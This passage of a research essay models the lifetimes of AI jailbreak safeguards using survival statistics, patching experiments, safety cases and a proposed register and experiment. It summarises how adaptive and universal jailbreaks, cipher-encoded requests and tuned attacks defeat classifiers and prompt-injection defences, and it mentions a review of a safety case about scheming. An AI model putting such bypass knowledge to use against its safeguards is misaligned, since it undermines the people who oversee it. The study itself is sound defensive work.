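| 3 | 0.20 | 5 weeks | Week 9 |
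| 4 | 0.14 | 7 weeks | Week 16 |
| 5 | 0.11 | 9 weeks | Week 25 |

These dates match a power law with a = 1 and b = 0.5, which predicts one break by week 1, two by week 4 and five by week 25. A copy of version 3 that has lasted a month is no safer than one released today, but the company's defences as a whole are getting harder to break because each version is stronger than the last.

Both statements are true, so it matters which one an analyst is testing. Pooling the versions would give a third answer. In a large sample with equal numbers of safeguards at each of these five hazards, the group's hazard would fall from 0.36 per week at launch to 0.18 after four weeks, as the weaker versions break and leave the sample. Safeguards would appear to harden with age even though no individual safeguard becomes harder to break.

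Engineers made this mistake with real machines. Lindqvist recounts how Proschan examined failures of the air conditioners on 17 Boeing 720 airplanes in 1963. When Proschan pooled the intervals between failures from all the planes, the failure rate seemed to fall with time since the last repair, and the trend was unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.007). But when he looked for a trend within each plane and combined the results, he found no significant trend. Some planes had less reliable air conditioners than others, and a later analysis that allowed for those differences found a slight trend in the other direction, with b at 1.16. On that estimate, the failure rate goes up about 12% each time a system's age doubles.

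Safeguard records have an advantage over fossils because a repaired safeguard can break many times. A species dies out only once, so it is hard to tell whether species become safer with age or the weak ones have already died out. Lindqvist explains that several failures per system make it possible to separate hidden differences between systems from a trend with age. One system's record isn't enough, though, because frequent breaks could mean either that it was weak from the start or that early breaks made later ones more likely.

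Even ten breaks leave a lot of uncertainty. NIST's *Power law (Duane) model* works through a 1,500-hour test in which a machine failed ten times while engineers improved it. Half of the failures came in the first 389 hours. The estimate of b is 0.48, and by the end the average time between failures had risen to about 310 hours, with an 80% interval of 158 to 549. For safeguards, ten dated universal jailbreaks against one company's successive versions would be an unusually good record.

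NIST's handbook puts typical values of b in industrial improvement tests between 0.4 and 0.7. Safeguards might not do as well because, unlike air conditioners, they face attackers who are trying to get better at breaking them. The handbook also assumes that the failure rate stays at its improved level once the engineers stop work. A company shouldn't rely on that assumption for a safeguard, because attackers may keep improving.

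### Whoever moves last tends to win

Experiments on patching usually stop after one side has responded to the other, so their results depend heavily on which side moved last.

*Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) tested a defence that is revised after attacks succeed. For each of six kinds of jailbreak, the researchers took one successful example, had a language model write 1,000 imitations of it, and retrained an input filter on them. The success rate of new attacks of the same kinds fell more than 240-fold. It fell more than 15-fold for altered versions that the filter hadn't been trained on. For example, a filter trained on requests written in a simple letter-shifting cipher or in character codes was tested on requests in Morse code. The retrained filter refused few additional harmless requests.

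That is much better than a minimal repair, at least for the kinds of attack the filter learned about, but for the safeguard as a whole it may still be close to a minimal repair. Suppose ten equally dangerous kinds of attack each contribute 0.01 per month to a total hazard of 0.1. A patch that cuts one of these contributions 15-fold lowers the total only to about 0.091. The gain would be large if most attackers rely on a few known methods, and small if they have many others to try.

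In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tuned an attack to each of 12 published defences, which were not then revised. Most of the defences had reported attack success rates near zero, but the tuned attacks beat most of them more than 90% of the time. One defence, RPO, resembles a patch because it adds a protective text that its designers had optimised against earlier attacks. Attacks written by a language model that learned from its own successes and failures got past it 98% of the time. Two others are meant to stop a chatbot from obeying instructions hidden in the documents it reads. Standard attacks on these succeeded as little as 1% of the time, but tuned attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time.

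For these three defences, Nasr and colleagues saw no measurable difference between the kinds of attack that worked with the defence in place and those that worked without it. The Red Queen argument depends on new kinds of threat, but here attackers succeeded by adapting familiar kinds of attack to the defence.

But the study doesn't show how quickly attackers cancel a revision. Nasr and colleagues gave the attackers plenty of computing power and tested whether each defence could be broken, not how much effort it took. A defence that made attacks take 100 times more effort could still have failed their test. The defenders also had no chance to respond, and neither did the attackers in Peng and colleagues' experiment. Peng and colleagues prepared the altered attacks themselves, and they warn that attackers who know how the patching works might design around it. An experiment in which attackers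 and defenders took many turns, with the effort needed for each break recorded, would be a much better test of the law.

Stronger AI models don't clearly help attackers or defenders more. Both experiments used language models, one to write attacks and the other to write imitation attacks for training the filter. In the patching experiment, using the strongest model instead of the weakest lowered attackers' success rate by about 40%. Writing more imitations helped more, lowering the success rate from 12% with none to about 1.3% with 1,000 per kind of attack.

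Patching also works only if the company notices the jailbreak quickly. Peng and colleagues assumed that a company can recognise harmful answers after sending them, but they acknowledge that a fast patch may be inadequate where a single answer can cause serious harm. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025), which sets out how a developer might argue that its safeguards are good enough, counts patching every 24 hours as part of the defence. An attacker who finds a universal jailbreak might then get only a few useful answers before the developer patches it. A red-teamer with prepared requests could get many more answers in the same 24 hours, so in the safety case's tests the developer patches early, once the red-teamer has had as many answers as a real attacker could use in a day.

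Once patches are this fast, the date of the first break matters less than how much of the time a safeguard is broken. If attackers need ten days on average to find a new jailbreak, and each one works for a day, the safeguard is broken about 9% of the time. Cutting the repair time to an hour would lower that to about 0.4%, even if attackers found new jailbreaks just as fast.

### What happened outside the laboratory

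Real defenders and attackers do take turns. Davies credits the improvement in safeguards to targeted investment, such as separate classifiers and extra training. His own team's attacks improved too, but the time needed for a universal biological jailbreak still went up between the two systems the AI Security Institute compared, so attackers seem to have cancelled only part of the gain in that comparison. Davies expects attacks to keep getting more complex where attackers are trying hard, and thinks defenders are a long way from solving the problem.

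After Amazon's report, Anthropic made a successful narrow repair that blocked the reported technique. This doesn't guarantee protection against other techniques, and Anthropic says it is probably impossible to make a model fully resistant to jailbreaks.

The clearest case of uneven revision is the change from Grok 4.3 to Grok 4.5, which removed the universal jailbreaks for biology but not those for the other four domains. Timm and colleagues tested the two versions about two weeks apart, using 500 jailbreaks put together by an experienced red-teamer. If the two versions were equally vulnerable and the jailbreaks were independent, the chance that all ten biology jailbreaks would be found on the older version would be about one in 1,000. The evidence is weaker than that because the jailbreaks share components, but the improvement in biology is probably real.

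When the testers assembled jailbreaks at random, Grok 4.5 even had more universal ones overall than its predecessor. The attacks weren't adapted to either version, so attackers can't have cancelled the revision's effect in the other four domains. More likely, the developer's changes never made those domains safer. Biology and chemistry safeguards on the same model can therefore have different histories, and an analyst who treats Grok's safeguards as a single system repaired once in July 2026 would miss where the revision helped and where it didn't.

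## How long should a defence be expected to last?

If a defence has a constant hazard and its owner knows the hazard, its age makes no difference to how much longer it should be expected to last. In practice nobody knows the hazard, so a clean record is a reason to expect the defence to last longer, even if it never gets any stronger. But a clean record is no evidence if nobody was attacking, and much weaker evidence if attackers' tools are improving quickly. A developer who claims that a safeguard is adequate should therefore say when the claim expires.

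### Remaining life at each age

The expected remaining life of a safeguard that is unbroken at age t is the area under the rest of its survival curve, divided by the share of safeguards that have lasted that long:

expected remaining life = (1/S(t)) ∫ S(u) du, over all ages u above t

If a defence has a constant hazard h, its probability of surviving to age t, S(t), is e^(−ht), and the area under the survival curve beyond t is e^(−ht)/h. Dividing the area by S(t) gives an expected remaining life of 1/h at every age. The exponential distribution is the only lifetime distribution with a constant failure rate, according to NIST's *Exponential*.

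The table compares this with three other cases. The first three rows use Weibull curves with an average life of ten months at launch.

| Hazard | At launch | After 6 months | After 12 months | After 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rises with age (k = 2) | 10 months | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| Constant (k = 1) | 10 months | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Falls with age (k = 0.5) | 10 months | 21 | 25 | 32 |
| Pareto law (α = 2) | – | 6 | 12 | 24 |

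A Pareto law applies to lifetimes above some minimum, t₀, and has the survival curve

S(t) = (t₀/t)^α

The expected remaining life is t/(α − 1), so it grows in proportion to the safeguard's age, t. When α is 2, a safeguard that has lasted a year should last another year on average, and one that has lasted two years should last another two.

This pattern is called the Lindy effect, after a deli whose regulars speculated about comedians' careers. In *The Lindy Effect*, Ord (2023) illustrates it with two books: one that has been in print for three hundred years is likely to stay in print longer than one that has been in print for three. Some writers use the term whenever expected remaining life grows with age, and others only when it equals age. Ord points out that the stricter definition is ambiguous, because the average and median remaining life can't both equal the age. If the average remaining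 life of a year-old safeguard is 12 months, the median is only about five, because a few very long-lived safeguards raise the average. Anyone who planned around the average would usually see the safeguard break sooner than expected.

The astrophysicist Richard Gott proposed a way to forecast a lifetime from age alone. If we see something at a random moment in its life, there is a 95% chance that we are in the middle 95% of that life, in which case its remaining life is between 1/39 of its age and 39 times its age. Gott tried this on the 44 Broadway plays running on the day the argument appeared, and all 42 that had closed by 2016 fell within their intervals. For a year-old safeguard, the interval runs from nine days to 39 years, which is too wide to plan with.

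People tend to ask about safeguards at a launch or after a scare, not at random moments. Ord also shows that estimating remaining life by age is too high half the time and too low half the time for anything. This holds even for people, though the estimate is terrible for them, since it predicts that a 90-year-old will live another 90 years.

### Good news without any hardening

Ord shows that the Lindy effect doesn't require a hazard that falls with age, as long as the size of the hazard is unknown. Every month without a break makes a high hazard less plausible, so the safeguard's expected remaining life grows even though the safeguard hasn't changed.

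The gamma distribution, which described a group of safeguards of different strengths, can also describe uncertainty about a single one. The rule for updating it is simple, and the National Academies' *Technical Details on Combining Information in Estimation* gives it for equipment that fails after some distance. Add the number of failures to the shape, a, and the amount of exposure to the rate, b. After t months without a break, the chance of lasting another u months is

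((b + t)/(b + t + u))^a

and the area under that curve is

expected remaining life = (b + t)/(a − 1)

Take a safeguard for which a is 2 and b is 6 months at release.

| Months unbroken | Expected remaining life | Median remaining life | Chance of a break next month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 months | 2.5 months | 27% |
| 6 | 12 months | 5.0 months | 15% |
| 12 | 18 months | 7.5 months | 10% |

A safeguard's expected remaining life is always six months plus its age, which is close to the Lindy effect, even though its hazard is constant. The year-old safeguard is therefore a better choice than a newer one, as it would be among the survivors of a mixed group.

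A break has the opposite effect. If the safeguard is broken once in the first six months and the company restores it to its original strength, a becomes 3, b becomes 12 and the expected wait until the next break is six months again. The forecast can therefore halve or double depending on whether one incident counts as a break, which was disputed in the case of Amazon's report on Claude Fable 5. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) deals with a similar problem in self-driving cars, where assessors may know how many failures happened but not what kind they were. It recommends calculating the confidence under every possibility and using the lowest figure.

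The forecast also depends on the starting assumptions, especially when there have been no breaks. If a is 1 instead of 2, the formula divides by zero and the expected remaining life is infinite, because that distribution gives too much weight to hazards very close to zero. Pierre-Simon Laplace's rule has the same problem. It assumes beforehand that every chance of success per attempt is equally likely, so after n failed attempts, the next has a 1/(n + 2) chance of succeeding. The expected wait is again infinite, though the median is about n more attempts.

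The bug bounty on Fable 5 drew about 100,000 attempts and produced no universal jailbreak. Given that result, Laplace's rule puts even odds on another 100,000 or so attempts producing one. That would take six weeks at the bounty's pace, or about four days if attempts came ten times as fast after launch. These times may be too long, because Laplace's rule uses a uniform starting assumption, and *A Safety Framework for Critical Systems Utilising Deep Neural Networks* (2020) warns that such an assumption can make results dangerously optimistic when there are few or no failures.

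### When survival means less

The update in the table assumes that attackers kept trying, that the public would have heard of any break, and that attacks stayed equally good. For safeguards, all three assumptions are often false.

A safeguard that nobody attacks for six months will have a clean record whether it is strong or weak, so the record is no evidence of its strength, and its expected remaining life is still six months. The exposure counted in b must therefore be time under attack, which excludes the period when Fable 5 was suspended.

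Attackers who keep their jailbreaks private distort the forecast more. Suppose half of the people who find a jailbreak do this. Six months without a public break then count as only three months of evidence, and the expected wait for the next new jailbreak is nine months instead of 12. There is also a 44% chance that somebody already has a working jailbreak that isn't public, assuming that private ones don't stop working.

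Better attack tools raise the hazard itself. If a new tool raises it fivefold just after the safeguard has gone six months without being broken, the safeguard's expected remaining life drops from 12 months to 2.4, which is less than its expected life at release. The six-month record still helps in comparing this safeguard with others of its kind, but it only covers weaker attacks.

Steady improvement in attack tools can nearly eliminate the increase in expected remaining life that comes with surviving longer. Ord finds that the Lindy effect persists when the hazard grows as a power of age, even a high power, if the hazard's scale is uncertain and could be very small. But the effect disappears if the hazard grows exponentially, as it would if attacks doubled in strength every six months. With the same starting uncertainty as in the table, that growth cuts the expected life at release from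 6 months to 3.4. After a year without a break, the expected remaining life is 4.1 months, compared with 18 without the growth, and it never exceeds 4.3 months however long the safeguard lasts.

The effect also fades if every safeguard of this kind has at least some minimum hazard. Once a safeguard has gone unbroken long enough to rule out most of the higher hazards, further months without a break barely change how long it should be expected to last.

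Evidence gathered before conditions change still counts afterwards, but for less. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) estimates how much it counts for when self-driving vehicles move to a new setting. In its example, an assessor is initially 80% confident that a vehicle is safe enough, and 200 failure-free scenarios in the new setting raise this to 84.4%. Adding 1,000 failure-free scenarios from the old setting raises it only to about 89.9%, and more of them would hardly help. The new setting had fewer difficult scenarios than the old one. A safeguard facing a new attack tool has moved to a harder setting, so its old record should probably count for less than in this example.

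### What zero breaks can rule out

An analyst who doesn't want to assume a starting distribution can ask which hazards a clean record makes implausible. The rule of three, which FAR.AI used to price jailbreaks, puts the limit at about 3/n per trial after n clean trials, with 95% confidence. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies*, on small medical trials, gives the exact limit as

1 − 0.05^(1/n)

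For ten trials the exact limit is 26% and the shortcut gives 30%, but beyond about 30 trials the two are nearly the same.

The same rule works for time if the hazard is constant. After twelve months without a break, we can be 95% confident that the hazard is below 3/12, or 0.25 per month, which means only that the average life is above four months. The table's 18 months is consistent with this because it averages over all the hazards that are still plausible, while four months is near the pessimistic end. Even on the table's assumptions, a year-old safeguard has about a 5% chance of a hazard above 0.26 per month.

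Ruling out a small hazard takes far more evidence than one safeguard can provide. To show that the hazard is below 0.01 per month, a company would need to observe 300 months without a safeguard being broken. It could do this by running 25 equally strong safeguards for a year each if they broke independently, but independence is unlikely because the same attack technique can work on several safeguards.

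Medicine has the same difficulty with drugs that seem to have no side effects. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises asking how thoroughly researchers looked for harm, how many patients they studied and for how long, before drawing conclusions from a finding of no harm. For a safeguard, a thorough search needs skilled attackers with a reason to succeed. The variety of their attacks matters as much as the number, because a thousand versions of one role-play prompt may amount to only a few independent trials.

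*The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) compares the usual calculation, which assumes independent tests, with a cautious one that allows for some doubt about independence. The two agree early on. As clean tests accumulate, confidence in the software climbs towards certainty under the usual calculation, but under the cautious one it climbs more slowly, peaks and then falls towards zero. It falls because an extremely long clean run could mean either that the software is excellent or that the tests are all checking the same thing.

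### Replacement and repair

Some companies may want to replace a safeguard on a schedule, before anybody breaks it. The effect depends on how the hazard changes with age. *Operations, Maintenance, and Industrial Scaling of MW-Class Orbital Data Centers* (2026), which has to plan repairs for computers in space, gives the long-run rate of failures when engineers replace each unit at age T or when it fails, whichever comes first:

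failures per month = (1 − S(T)) / ∫ S(t) dt, over ages from 0 to T

The numerator is the chance that a unit fails before its replacement date, and the integral is the average time it spends in service. With a constant hazard h, the numerator is 1 − e^(−hT) and the integral is (1 − e^(−hT))/h. The failure rate is therefore h for every T, so replacing units on a schedule prevents no more failures than replacing them only after they break.

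Here is the result for the three Weibull cases from the first table, each with an average life of ten months.

| Hazard | Breaks per year, replacing only after a break | Breaks per year, also replacing at six months |
|---|---|---|
| Rises with age (k = 2) | 1.2 | 0.5 |
| Constant (k = 1) | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Falls with age (k = 0.5) | 1.2 | 2.7 |

If a safeguard's risk of being broken falls with age, repeatedly replacing it more than doubles the number of breaks, because each replacement restarts the risky early months. In *Development of a Mathematica Tool for Implementation of a Prognostics Decision-Making Process*, a US Army report on vehicle parts, Cushing (2006) therefore recommends scheduled replacement only for parts that wear out, and only where a failure in use costs more than a planned replacement. A broken safeguard surely costs more than a planned update, so the decision depends on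 whether safeguards wear out. Attackers seem to learn a new software release over its first months, which is some reason to think that safeguards might wear out, but the evidence for AI is thin.

An "equivalent" replacement also has to be equally strong, which a company can't easily check. In the earlier example of an unknown but constant hazard, a year-old safeguard is expected to last another 18 months, and an untested replacement of the same kind only six. Swapping them discards a year of evidence that the old one is hard to break. A company that has built a demonstrably stronger safeguard should install it however old the current one is, much as orbital data centres would replace working computers with newer ones that do more per watt.

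Once a safeguard does break, the time it takes to repair matters as much as how long it lasted. Over many cycles,

share of time broken = average repair time / (average life + average repair time)

A safeguard that lasts 30 days on average and takes three days to repair is broken 3/33 of the time, or about 9%. Doubling its life to 60 days or halving the repair time to a day and a half would each lower this to about 5%. The formula uses only averages, so it holds whether the hazard rises, falls or stays constant with age. A company can therefore reduce the time its safeguard is broken without knowing whether Van Valen's law holds, and faster repair may be the cheaper way to do it.

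But repair time starts when the attacker first has a working jailbreak, so it includes the time the company takes to notice. If a private jailbreak goes unnoticed for a month, the share in this example rises to more than half, even if the patch takes an hour.

### A safety case that assumes the worst

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* describes how an imaginary developer could argue this for an AI assistant that might help novices cause large-scale harm. The paper measures a safeguard by how long people have to spend getting around it.

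Experts write a set of harmful requests that represents what a misuser would need. Red-teamers then try to get the AI to answer them, and the developer records how many requests each red-teamer has completed over time. The developer also adds the time a real misuser would spend getting around account bans. The resulting curve, E(r), gives the time needed to evade the safeguards for r requests.

The developer then works out what the delay does to risk. If a novice could make Q useful requests a day without safeguards, completing r requests would take r/Q days. With safeguards, the novice has to work for r/Q + E(r) days to reach the same chance of success. The expected harm per year is

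aD ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

where a is the number of attempts per year, D is the damage from a successful one, p(t) is the chance of success after t days of work, and f(t) describes how long people are willing to work. The developer subtracts the harm expected if the assistant didn't exist, and what remains is the risk that the assistant adds.

Suppose, for illustration, that a project needs 90 requests at three a day, which takes 30 days, and that safeguards add another 60 days. If the time people are willing to persist is exponentially distributed with a mean of 30 days, 37% would last the original 30 days but only 5% would last all 90, so the safeguards can prevent most of the harm even if they can be broken.

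This calculation fails if one person finds a universal jailbreak and posts it. E(r) then drops to almost nothing for everybody, and the 5% rises back towards 37%. The safety case assumes that this happens, and simulates a sudden, complete failure of the safeguards while novices are at various stages of their attempts. With the example's settings, the risk takes three months to cross the acceptable limit, because the attempts take a long time. The developer promises to fix the safeguards or restrict access within one month of seeing that the risk is heading over the limit, which leaves about two months to notice.

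That is a good way to handle an unknown lifetime, because the argument doesn't require predicting when the safeguard will break or knowing how the risk of a break changes with age. The risk matters mainly because it affects how often the developer has to deal with an emergency. A developer whose safeguards last ten months on average should expect one about once a year.

The margin is less certain than the promise. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* calls the one-month period arbitrary and its model a toy with highly uncertain numbers. It says the method suits harms that take weeks of work, not ones that need only a few answers. Its simulation also assumes that news of a jailbreak doesn't attract more attempts. It probably would, and the risk would then cross the limit sooner.

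The other difficulty is noticing that a jailbreak exists. The developer keeps red-teamers working throughout deployment and lets them search social media and buy jailbreaks on black markets, so it should find a widely shared jailbreak quickly. A private one is harder to find. If the red team discovered it at a constant hazard of 0.5 per month, the chance of missing it for two months would be 37%. But fewer people could use a private jailbreak, so the risk should grow more slowly than in the simulation.

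### What an adequacy claim should say about its expiry

If a claim that a safeguard is adequate has no end date, it covers an unlimited number of future attacks. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) conservatively estimates the confidence we can have that software will survive a given number of future uses. As that number grows, the confidence shrinks to the probability that the software has no faults. Even Anthropic thinks full resistance to jailbreaks is probably impossible, so for a jailbreak safeguard that probability is close to zero. A claim that such a safeguard is adequate can therefore be well supported only if it covers a limited period.

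Aviation regulators face a similar problem, because no test programme can cover the life of an aircraft type. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) notes that the Airbus A320 series had made more than 62 million flights, while testing before certification might include only about a thousand. It argues that certification needs to provide confidence only for the first six months or so, when few of the aircraft are flying. A clean record from that period supports a claim about the next six months with a larger fleet.

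AI companies could extend their claims in the same way, starting with a limited group of users. The method is riskier for them because attackers, unlike the weather that threatens aircraft, can spend a clean six months practising. Each extension should require testing the safeguard with new attacks, as well as a clean record.

A developer can use the hazard to choose the length of each period. Suppose it accepts at most a 5% chance that the safeguard will break before the next test. If the hazard is known to be a constant 0.1 per month, the developer should test about every 16 days, however old the safeguard is. If the hazard is constant but unknown, with the same starting uncertainty as before, the interval is five days at release and 14 days after a year without a break. A rising hazard would require shorter and shorter intervals. These figures cover only how often to test, and a test helps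 only if the testers can find what an attacker would find.

Some events should end a claim about a safeguard early. The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* asks developers to justify why a safeguard will keep meeting its requirements over time and to plan regular reassessments, because new jailbreaks can make it inadequate after launch. The institute also lists significant changes to a deployed system and newly discovered ways around safeguards among its reasons to test again. By that standard, Anthropic's loosening of its biology classifiers would call for a new test, even though nobody had broken them.

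*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) examines Google DeepMind's argument that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked the ability to cause severe harm by covertly pursuing goals its developers didn't intend. The reviewers wanted the company to state and justify how long the argument would stay valid, and to say what observed behaviour would invalidate it. They were concerned that the company was actively trying to improve some of the abilities whose absence the argument relied on.

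For a safeguard, such a statement could include numbers as well as events. A developer might write that the claim covers universal jailbreaks in biology and is based on 2,000 hours of expert attack against the current classifier. The claim would lapse after three months, after any change to the classifier, or as soon as a tester finds a universal jailbreak in less than 100 hours. Timm and colleagues already do part of this for their leaderboard. They date their results to the week of 13 July 2026, label their standard version 1.0 and plan to revise it as attacks improve.

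## What data would settle the question?

To find out whether a safeguard's risk of being broken depends on its age, researchers would need a dated record of attacks on many safeguards and an experiment that attacks the same safeguards again as they get older. Nobody has published either. The dispute over whether AI agents have a half-life shows that a larger collection of one-off tests wouldn't be enough.

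### The agent half-life debate

An AI agent is a model that carries out a task over many steps. METR tests agents on tasks of different lengths, measured by how long a person needs for each. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), Ord proposed that an agent's hazard is constant per minute of that human time. If so, the task length at which an agent succeeds 80% of the time should be about 0.32 of the length at which it succeeds half the time. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the two lengths were 15 and 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25, which Ord considered close enough to 0.32 given the noise.

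In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, Ord gave up the idea of a constant hazard rate after Gus Hamilton fitted Weibull distributions to METR's data. The shape parameter k was below 1 for every model, which means the hazard rate falls as a task goes on. It was about 0.6 for most agents and 0.37 for humans. But Ord had already warned in a footnote to his 2025 paper that hidden differences between tasks could produce the same pattern.

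Ruiqi Zhao proved in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that if such a fit gives a shape of 0.6, the true shape within each task could be anything from 0.6 upwards, so the hazard could be falling, constant or rising. When Zhao simulated tasks that differed in difficulty but each had a constant hazard, the fitted shape was 0.53. Adding more tasks would make the estimate of 0.6 more precise but would not rule out any of the three possibilities.

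Running each task more than once does help. Suppose a task has an unknown difficulty Z, and an agent completes it with probability e^(−Z(t/s)^k), where t is the task's length and s sets the scale. The chance that two independent runs both succeed is the square of that, which doubles the exponent. Making the task 2^(1/k) times longer would also double it. Averaged over all tasks, with S(t) as the success rate for single runs,

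chance that two runs both succeed at length t = S(2^(1/k) × t)

If k is 1, an agent should complete a one-hour task twice in a row as often as it completes a two-hour task once. The matching single task is four hours long if k is 0.5 and about 85 minutes long if k is 2. When Zhao applied this to METR's data, no analysis gave clear evidence of a falling hazard. For several of the most capable models, including all five in the older of two data releases, the estimated k was above 1.

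That result still depends on comparing different tasks, and on the assumption that the first half hour of a long task is as hard as a half-hour task. Zhao tested a similar assumption on chains of arithmetic steps. The model Qwen3-8B got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when the chain ended there, but in only 573 of 800 when the same chain continued to step 48. METR's data usually can't reveal this problem because they record only whether an agent finished. Researchers could detect it by recording where each run first went wrong on the same task at two lengths.

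### From agents to safeguards

Most published red-team results resemble METR's single-run data, so fitting a Weibull distribution to them and finding a shape parameter below 1 wouldn't show that any safeguard becomes harder to break with age.

To get the equivalent of a repeated run, several teams would attack the same unchanged classifier without sharing what they find. The formula then applies to hours of attack instead of task length. If the hazard per hour is constant, a classifier should withstand two teams for 20 hours each as often as it withstands one team for 40. If attackers learn as they go, the single team is more likely to break it. However, teams that know the same public tricks don't succeed independently, and Zhao shows that this kind of correlation makes the hazard seem to rise.

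Testers should also log how many hours into the test each break occurs, not just the length of the contract. A team with 100 hours may spend the first ten studying the target, so those ten hours aren't equivalent to a ten-hour test.

### A register of safeguards

In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) surveyed 12 systems for reporting AI flaws, whose forms have between 7 and 53 fields. Most ask for the model's name but have no set field for its version, which developers say they need to fix a flaw. Only two ask whether the reporter has already made the flaw public. Longpre and colleagues built a better form, which can send one report to several companies. But any reporting form collects only failures. To include safeguards that hold, a register would have to open an entry for each safeguard on the day it goes live.

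The table shows what an entry needs, using Claude Fable 5's launch safeguards as the example.

| Field | Entry for Fable 5's launch safeguards |
|---|---|
| Version and release date | Launch version, 9 June 2026 |
| Attack effort over time | About 1,000 hours in the bug bounty; unknown after launch |
| Definition of a break | A universal jailbreak |
| Discovery date | No universal jailbreak known by 30 June; date for Amazon's lesser bypass unpublished |
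| Disclosure date | Amazon's bypass: to US officials on 11 June |
| Patch date | 1 July, when a new classifier starts its own entry |
| Withdrawal date and reason | 12 June, because of government export controls |

The register should list lesser bypasses too, with the technique behind each, so that analysts can apply a different definition of a break later.

Software records show why discovery, disclosure and repair need separate dates. *PoCEvolve* (2026) examined 26,803 public records of software flaws with a traceable fix. In 97.1% of them, programmers had written the fix before the flaw became public. The median gap was 18 days and the mean was 147, so some flaws must have stayed private long after the fix was written.

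Testers may also not know which version they are attacking. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* gives them an alias that points to whatever model and classifiers are live on its most advanced system, so someone who works on a jailbreak for three months may attack several versions. The register would therefore need a daily log of what the alias pointed to.

Safety cases could use these records immediately. In the simulation from *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, the analyst chooses the date a universal jailbreak appears. With these records, the analyst could instead draw that date from the lifetimes of similar safeguards.

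### How to analyse the register

An analyst should start by plotting Kaplan–Meier curves for each group of similar safeguards, with survival on a log scale, once against months and once against hours of attack. If the curve flattens over months but is straight over hours of attack, attackers have probably lost interest.

The next step is to fit a Weibull hazard, and then a more flexible one with a separate rate for each range of ages. The flexible version matters because a Weibull hazard can't rise and then fall, and the actual hazard might do so if attackers studied a new release intensively and then moved on.

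The model then needs terms for effort and date:

hazard per month = strength × effort × date effect × age effect

Van Valen's law predicts that the age effect is the same at every age. Unfortunately, newer safeguards may also be stronger, and a safeguard's launch date plus its age always equals today's date. Suppose the logarithm of the hazard changes by a for each month of age, p for each month on the calendar and c for each month later that a safeguard launches. Then

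a × age + p × date + c × launch date = (a + p) × age + (c + p) × launch date

We can estimate a + p and c + p from the register, but not a, p and c separately. If better tools raise every hazard by 5% a month, and designers offset this exactly in each new release, every safeguard starts with the same hazard, which then rises by 5% a month. The record would look the same if tools and designs never changed and ageing alone raised each safeguard's hazard by 5% a month. A Weibull model will still produce an estimate of the age effect, because its age term isn't linear, but the estimate will depend heavily on that choice of formula. To separate the three effects, someone has to measure one of them independently, for instance by attacking old and new safeguards with the same tools.

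The analysis should next allow for hidden differences in strength between safeguards, starting with a model in which strengths differ but stay fixed, like the one Tikhonov and colleagues fitted to marine genera. The analyst can use repeated breaks of one safeguard, or attacks by several teams, to estimate how much strengths vary. The effect of a new attack tool is easier to estimate because the analyst can compare attacks on the same safeguard with and without the tool, much as *Helpful to a Fault* does for the attacker's language.

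Finally, the error estimates must group breaks by shared technique, because a large count can otherwise be misleading. In *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?* (2026), AI attackers won 115 of the 117 rounds in which an AI defender had changed a program's code. But the rounds came from continuing sessions in which the attacker could build on earlier work, so they aren't 117 independent tests of a patch.

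### How many breaks are enough?

If every safeguard in the sample eventually breaks, the standard error of the logarithm of k is about 0.78/√d, where d is the number of breaks. The 0.78 is √6/π. For an 80% chance of detecting an age effect at the usual 5% significance level, ln k has to be about 2.8 standard errors away from zero, so

d ≈ (2.8 × 0.78 / ln k)²

If most safeguards are still unbroken when the record ends, the 0.78 rises towards 1, and the study needs more breaks.

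| True Weibull shape | Breaks needed if every safeguard breaks | Breaks needed if most are still unbroken |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10 | 17 |
| 0.7 | 38 | 62 |
| 0.8 | 96 | 158 |
| 0.9 | 430 | 710 |

With a hazard of around 0.1 per month, about 70% of safeguards break within a year, so observing even 38 breaks in that time would require at least 54 safeguards. If each technique breaks four safeguards at once, the study would need about 152 breaks to provide as much information as 38 independent ones.

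These numbers are enough to show that a group's hazard falls with age, but not why. Hamilton's estimates for agents were precise enough to convince Ord, but the pattern could still have come entirely from differences between tasks.

### Freeze some safeguards and patch others

An experiment can avoid this problem because safeguards are software, and testers can keep attacking one after it breaks.

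Suppose researchers train 240 classifiers from the same recipe, varying the training examples so that the classifiers differ slightly. They randomly assign 80 to each of three groups. Classifiers in the frozen group go online and never change. Those in the patched group also go online, but engineers repair them every month using the jailbreaks people find. The sealed group stays offline and unchanged, so outsiders can't study it.

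Testers would spend ten hours attacking each classifier at launch and every three months for a year. They would keep testing classifiers that somebody has already broken, because dropping these weak ones could make the rest look safer. With 80 classifiers per group, the study would have about an 80% chance of detecting a difference in a single round if 40% of one group and 20% of the other were broken.

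The testers use two sets of tools in separate trials. The first is automated and stays as it was on launch day, with the same attacks, harmful requests and judge. Its results on the frozen and sealed groups should change only by chance, so any larger change means that something is wrong with the measurement. The second set contains the best tools available in each round, and the testers use the same tools on all three groups.

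The fixed toolset is necessary because results from different toolsets aren't comparable. In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, jailbreaks raised the rate of unsafe answers by 7.6 percentage points, compared with 19.8 points in the previous release. This drop doesn't show that safety improved, because the models, prompts, attacks and automated judges also changed between releases, and the benchmark's report warns against reading it that way.

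| Result | Claim it favours |
|---|---|
| All three groups break equally often in the same round | Age makes no difference |
| The patched group breaks less often than the sealed group, even with current tools | Hazard falls with age because patches accumulate |
| The frozen group breaks more often than the sealed group with current tools | Hazard rises with age because attackers study a fixed target |
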